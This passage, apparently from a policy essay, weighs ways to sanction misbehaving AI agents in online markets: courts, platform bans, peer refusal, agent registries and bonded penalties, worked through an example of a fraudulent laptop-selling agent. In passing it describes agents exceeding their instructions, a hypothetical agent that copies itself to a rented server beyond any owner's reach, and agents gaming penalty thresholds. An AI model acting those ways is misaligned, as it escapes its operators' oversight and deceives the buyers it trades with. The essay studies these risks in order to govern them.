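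Negligence law offers a partial answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. Since there are several published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, an operator would struggle to argue that such behavior was unforeseeable. The paper also cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

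A harder objection to relying on courts is that they need a defendant. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California could sue only because it knew whose agents were involved. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and controlled its own money might have no owner to sue. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has yet documented such an agent. But operators who use pseudonyms, live abroad or have no money can create much the same difficulty with existing technology.

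Courts are also too slow and expensive for a dispute over one laptop, and regulators do not want that role. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency should not oversee AI in general.

### Platforms that remove agents

A platform can act within seconds, already holds the logs and can remove an agent without knowing who owns it. In the simulated town, only a fast ban could have protected the other agents from the main offender. Tomašev and colleagues favour protocols that automatically freeze malfunctioning agents, and Ye and Steinhardt built their reporting system around removal by the platform.

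The platform is seldom a neutral enforcer. It earns fees from the sellers it judges and may compete with some of them. The risk of losing users restrains it only if they notice the abuse and leave quickly.

A platform could still act quickly if it had less power over the final outcome. For example, it could suspend an agent for three days on its own authority but need an outside reviewer's agreement to remove the agent permanently. A wrongly suspended seller that normally makes $100 a day would lose $300 instead of its whole business. The reviewer could still be biased or open to bribes, so the methods for checking enforcers would matter for reviewers too.

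Removal also protects only one platform. A seller removed from one platform can open an account on another, where nobody knows its record.

### Peers that refuse to deal

Traders can keep refusing to deal with an offender when it moves to another platform. They need no special power to do this, and the offender would have to bribe many of them to escape it. Guala's evidence that small societies rely mostly on gossip and avoidance also suggests that people find refusal easier to sustain than costly fines.

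Without reliable information, however, refusing to trade punishes whoever has the worst reputation, even if it is undeserved. On today's public registries, anyone can ruin a reputation for a few cents. Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that agents should refuse only after a public judgment. Buyers' agents would still decide for themselves whether to trade, but a rival's accusation alone would not be grounds for refusing.

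Sanctioning an agent requires a dependable link between the verdict and the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Its proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent, tie it to one or more identified legal persons and check its acts against machine-readable legal terms as it operates. Someone entitled to do so could also revoke the agent's authority. The paper argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

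Such a registry could also record verified breaches, so that each breach lowered the agent's standing with every counterparty. Buyers might deal with a seller only through escrow after its first breach, and buy nothing from it worth more than $50 after its second. This would resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived communities, although each buyer would set its own limits.

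Shared records also spread mistakes. If a false verdict costs an honest seller $500 a month on one board, the loss could reach $10,000 a month when twenty boards rely on the same registry. Many buyers' agents may also run on the same model and react identically, leaving no one willing to give the seller a second chance. The more traders rely on one verdict, the more they need a quick way to correct it, and the correction has to reach everyone who received the verdict.

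Dishonest operators also have little reason to register. The AULA paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits. Traders could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but this would shut out honest operators who want privacy.

### Bonds for defendants nobody can reach

A bond collects money before anything goes wrong, so the victim doesn't have to find whoever is responsible. Eric Alston, of the University of Wyoming College of Law, makes the fullest case for this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). Alston is mainly concerned with operators who are pseudonymous, penniless or outside the court's jurisdiction, and with harms that arise from many agents acting at once, each of them harmless on its own.

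The proposal combines five features:

- An agent cannot get a credential to enter the market without posting a bond.
- The venue holds the money, with priority over other claims on it.
- The agent forfeits money automatically when a defined trigger occurs.
- Exclusion from the market attaches to the same credential.
- The bond also covers harm to third parties that results from many agents' interactions.

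Alston notes that blockchain networks and large commercial venues already use parts of this system, and argues that bonds affect an agent's calculations more directly than lawsuits do. The penalty is immediate and predictable, and it comes out of resources the agent controls. This is plausible for agents with commercial goals, although small announced fines made some purchasing agents less likely to follow a rule.

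Agents can jointly cause harm that none would cause alone. Suppose 40 agents each send 300 requests an hour to a website that can handle 10,000. Their combined 12,000 requests crash the site, which costs its owner $800. No agent did anything unusual, so a court would have trouble choosing a defendant. A bond rule could take $20 from each agent, but this would be more like a toll than a punishment because no agent broke an individual limit. It might still encourage operators to spread their agents' requests over the day.

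Automatic penalties are easy to game. If a laptop seller forfeits its bond when its return rate exceeds a limit, it can keep returns just below that limit, and competitors could buy its laptops and return them to push it over. Alston declines to propose an "optimal" bond because agents will optimise against any penalty rule. In the abstract, Alston instead recommends variation between settings and keeps some role for human discretion.

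That concession weakens the case for full automation but not the case for bonds. Holding the money in advance and deciding automatically when to take it are separate choices. A board could automatically penalise a late delivery, which a computer can recognise, and leave a person to judge a disputed battery.

### The laptop seller, known and unknown

In the earlier example of the classifieds board, five firms' agents sell refurbished laptops, and one of them advertises worn batteries as new. If the dishonest agent has sold two laptops a day for 20 days at $300 each, and the worn battery makes each one worth $100 less than promised, the 40 buyers have lost $4,000 in total.

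| Task | Known operators | Anonymous operators |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Buyers complain; the board inspects a few laptops | The same, with more inspections of new sellers |
| Judging | A technician tests the battery and the board applies its published rules | The same, but an outside evaluator decides |
| Imposing | The board suspends the agent, the firm pays refunds and buyers' agents may refuse to deal | The board uses held payments and the bond for refunds, then cancels the agent's credential |
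| Reviewing | An independent reviewer, then a court | An independent reviewer; a court if the operator comes forward |

When the operator is known, the board can start leniently, because it can still reach the firm if the problem proves serious. The firm can refund the $4,000 and change its agent's instructions. If it refuses, a consumer authority can step in. In California, a court that counted each sale as a violation could impose penalties of up to 40 × $2,500 = $100,000, which would hurt a small seller far more than $400,000 would hurt OpenAI. Under the FTC's reasoning about Rytr, the developer of the agent's model would probably not have to pay unless it had reason to know about the fraud.

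When the operator is anonymous, the board has to secure money for compensation beforehand. If it holds each payment for 14 days, it will still have the $8,400 paid for the last 28 laptops when the fraud is discovered, which is more than enough to compensate those buyers. It will already have paid the seller for the first 12 laptops, but a $1,200 bond would cover those buyers' losses. A buyer who discovers the fault six months later may get nothing, because the board can't hold the bond forever.

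An operator can appeal anonymously by signing the appeal with the cryptographic key that registered the agent. The outside evaluator matters more here than in the first case, because an anonymous operator is unlikely to go to court and the board would be deciding whether to keep money it already holds. Any forfeited money left after refunds should therefore go to someone other than the board.

This protection requires honest anonymous sellers to wait two weeks for every payment and tie up $1,200. The board could waive both requirements for firms that prove who they are. Operators would then have a financial reason to identify themselves, and those who valued their privacy more than the money could still trade anonymously.
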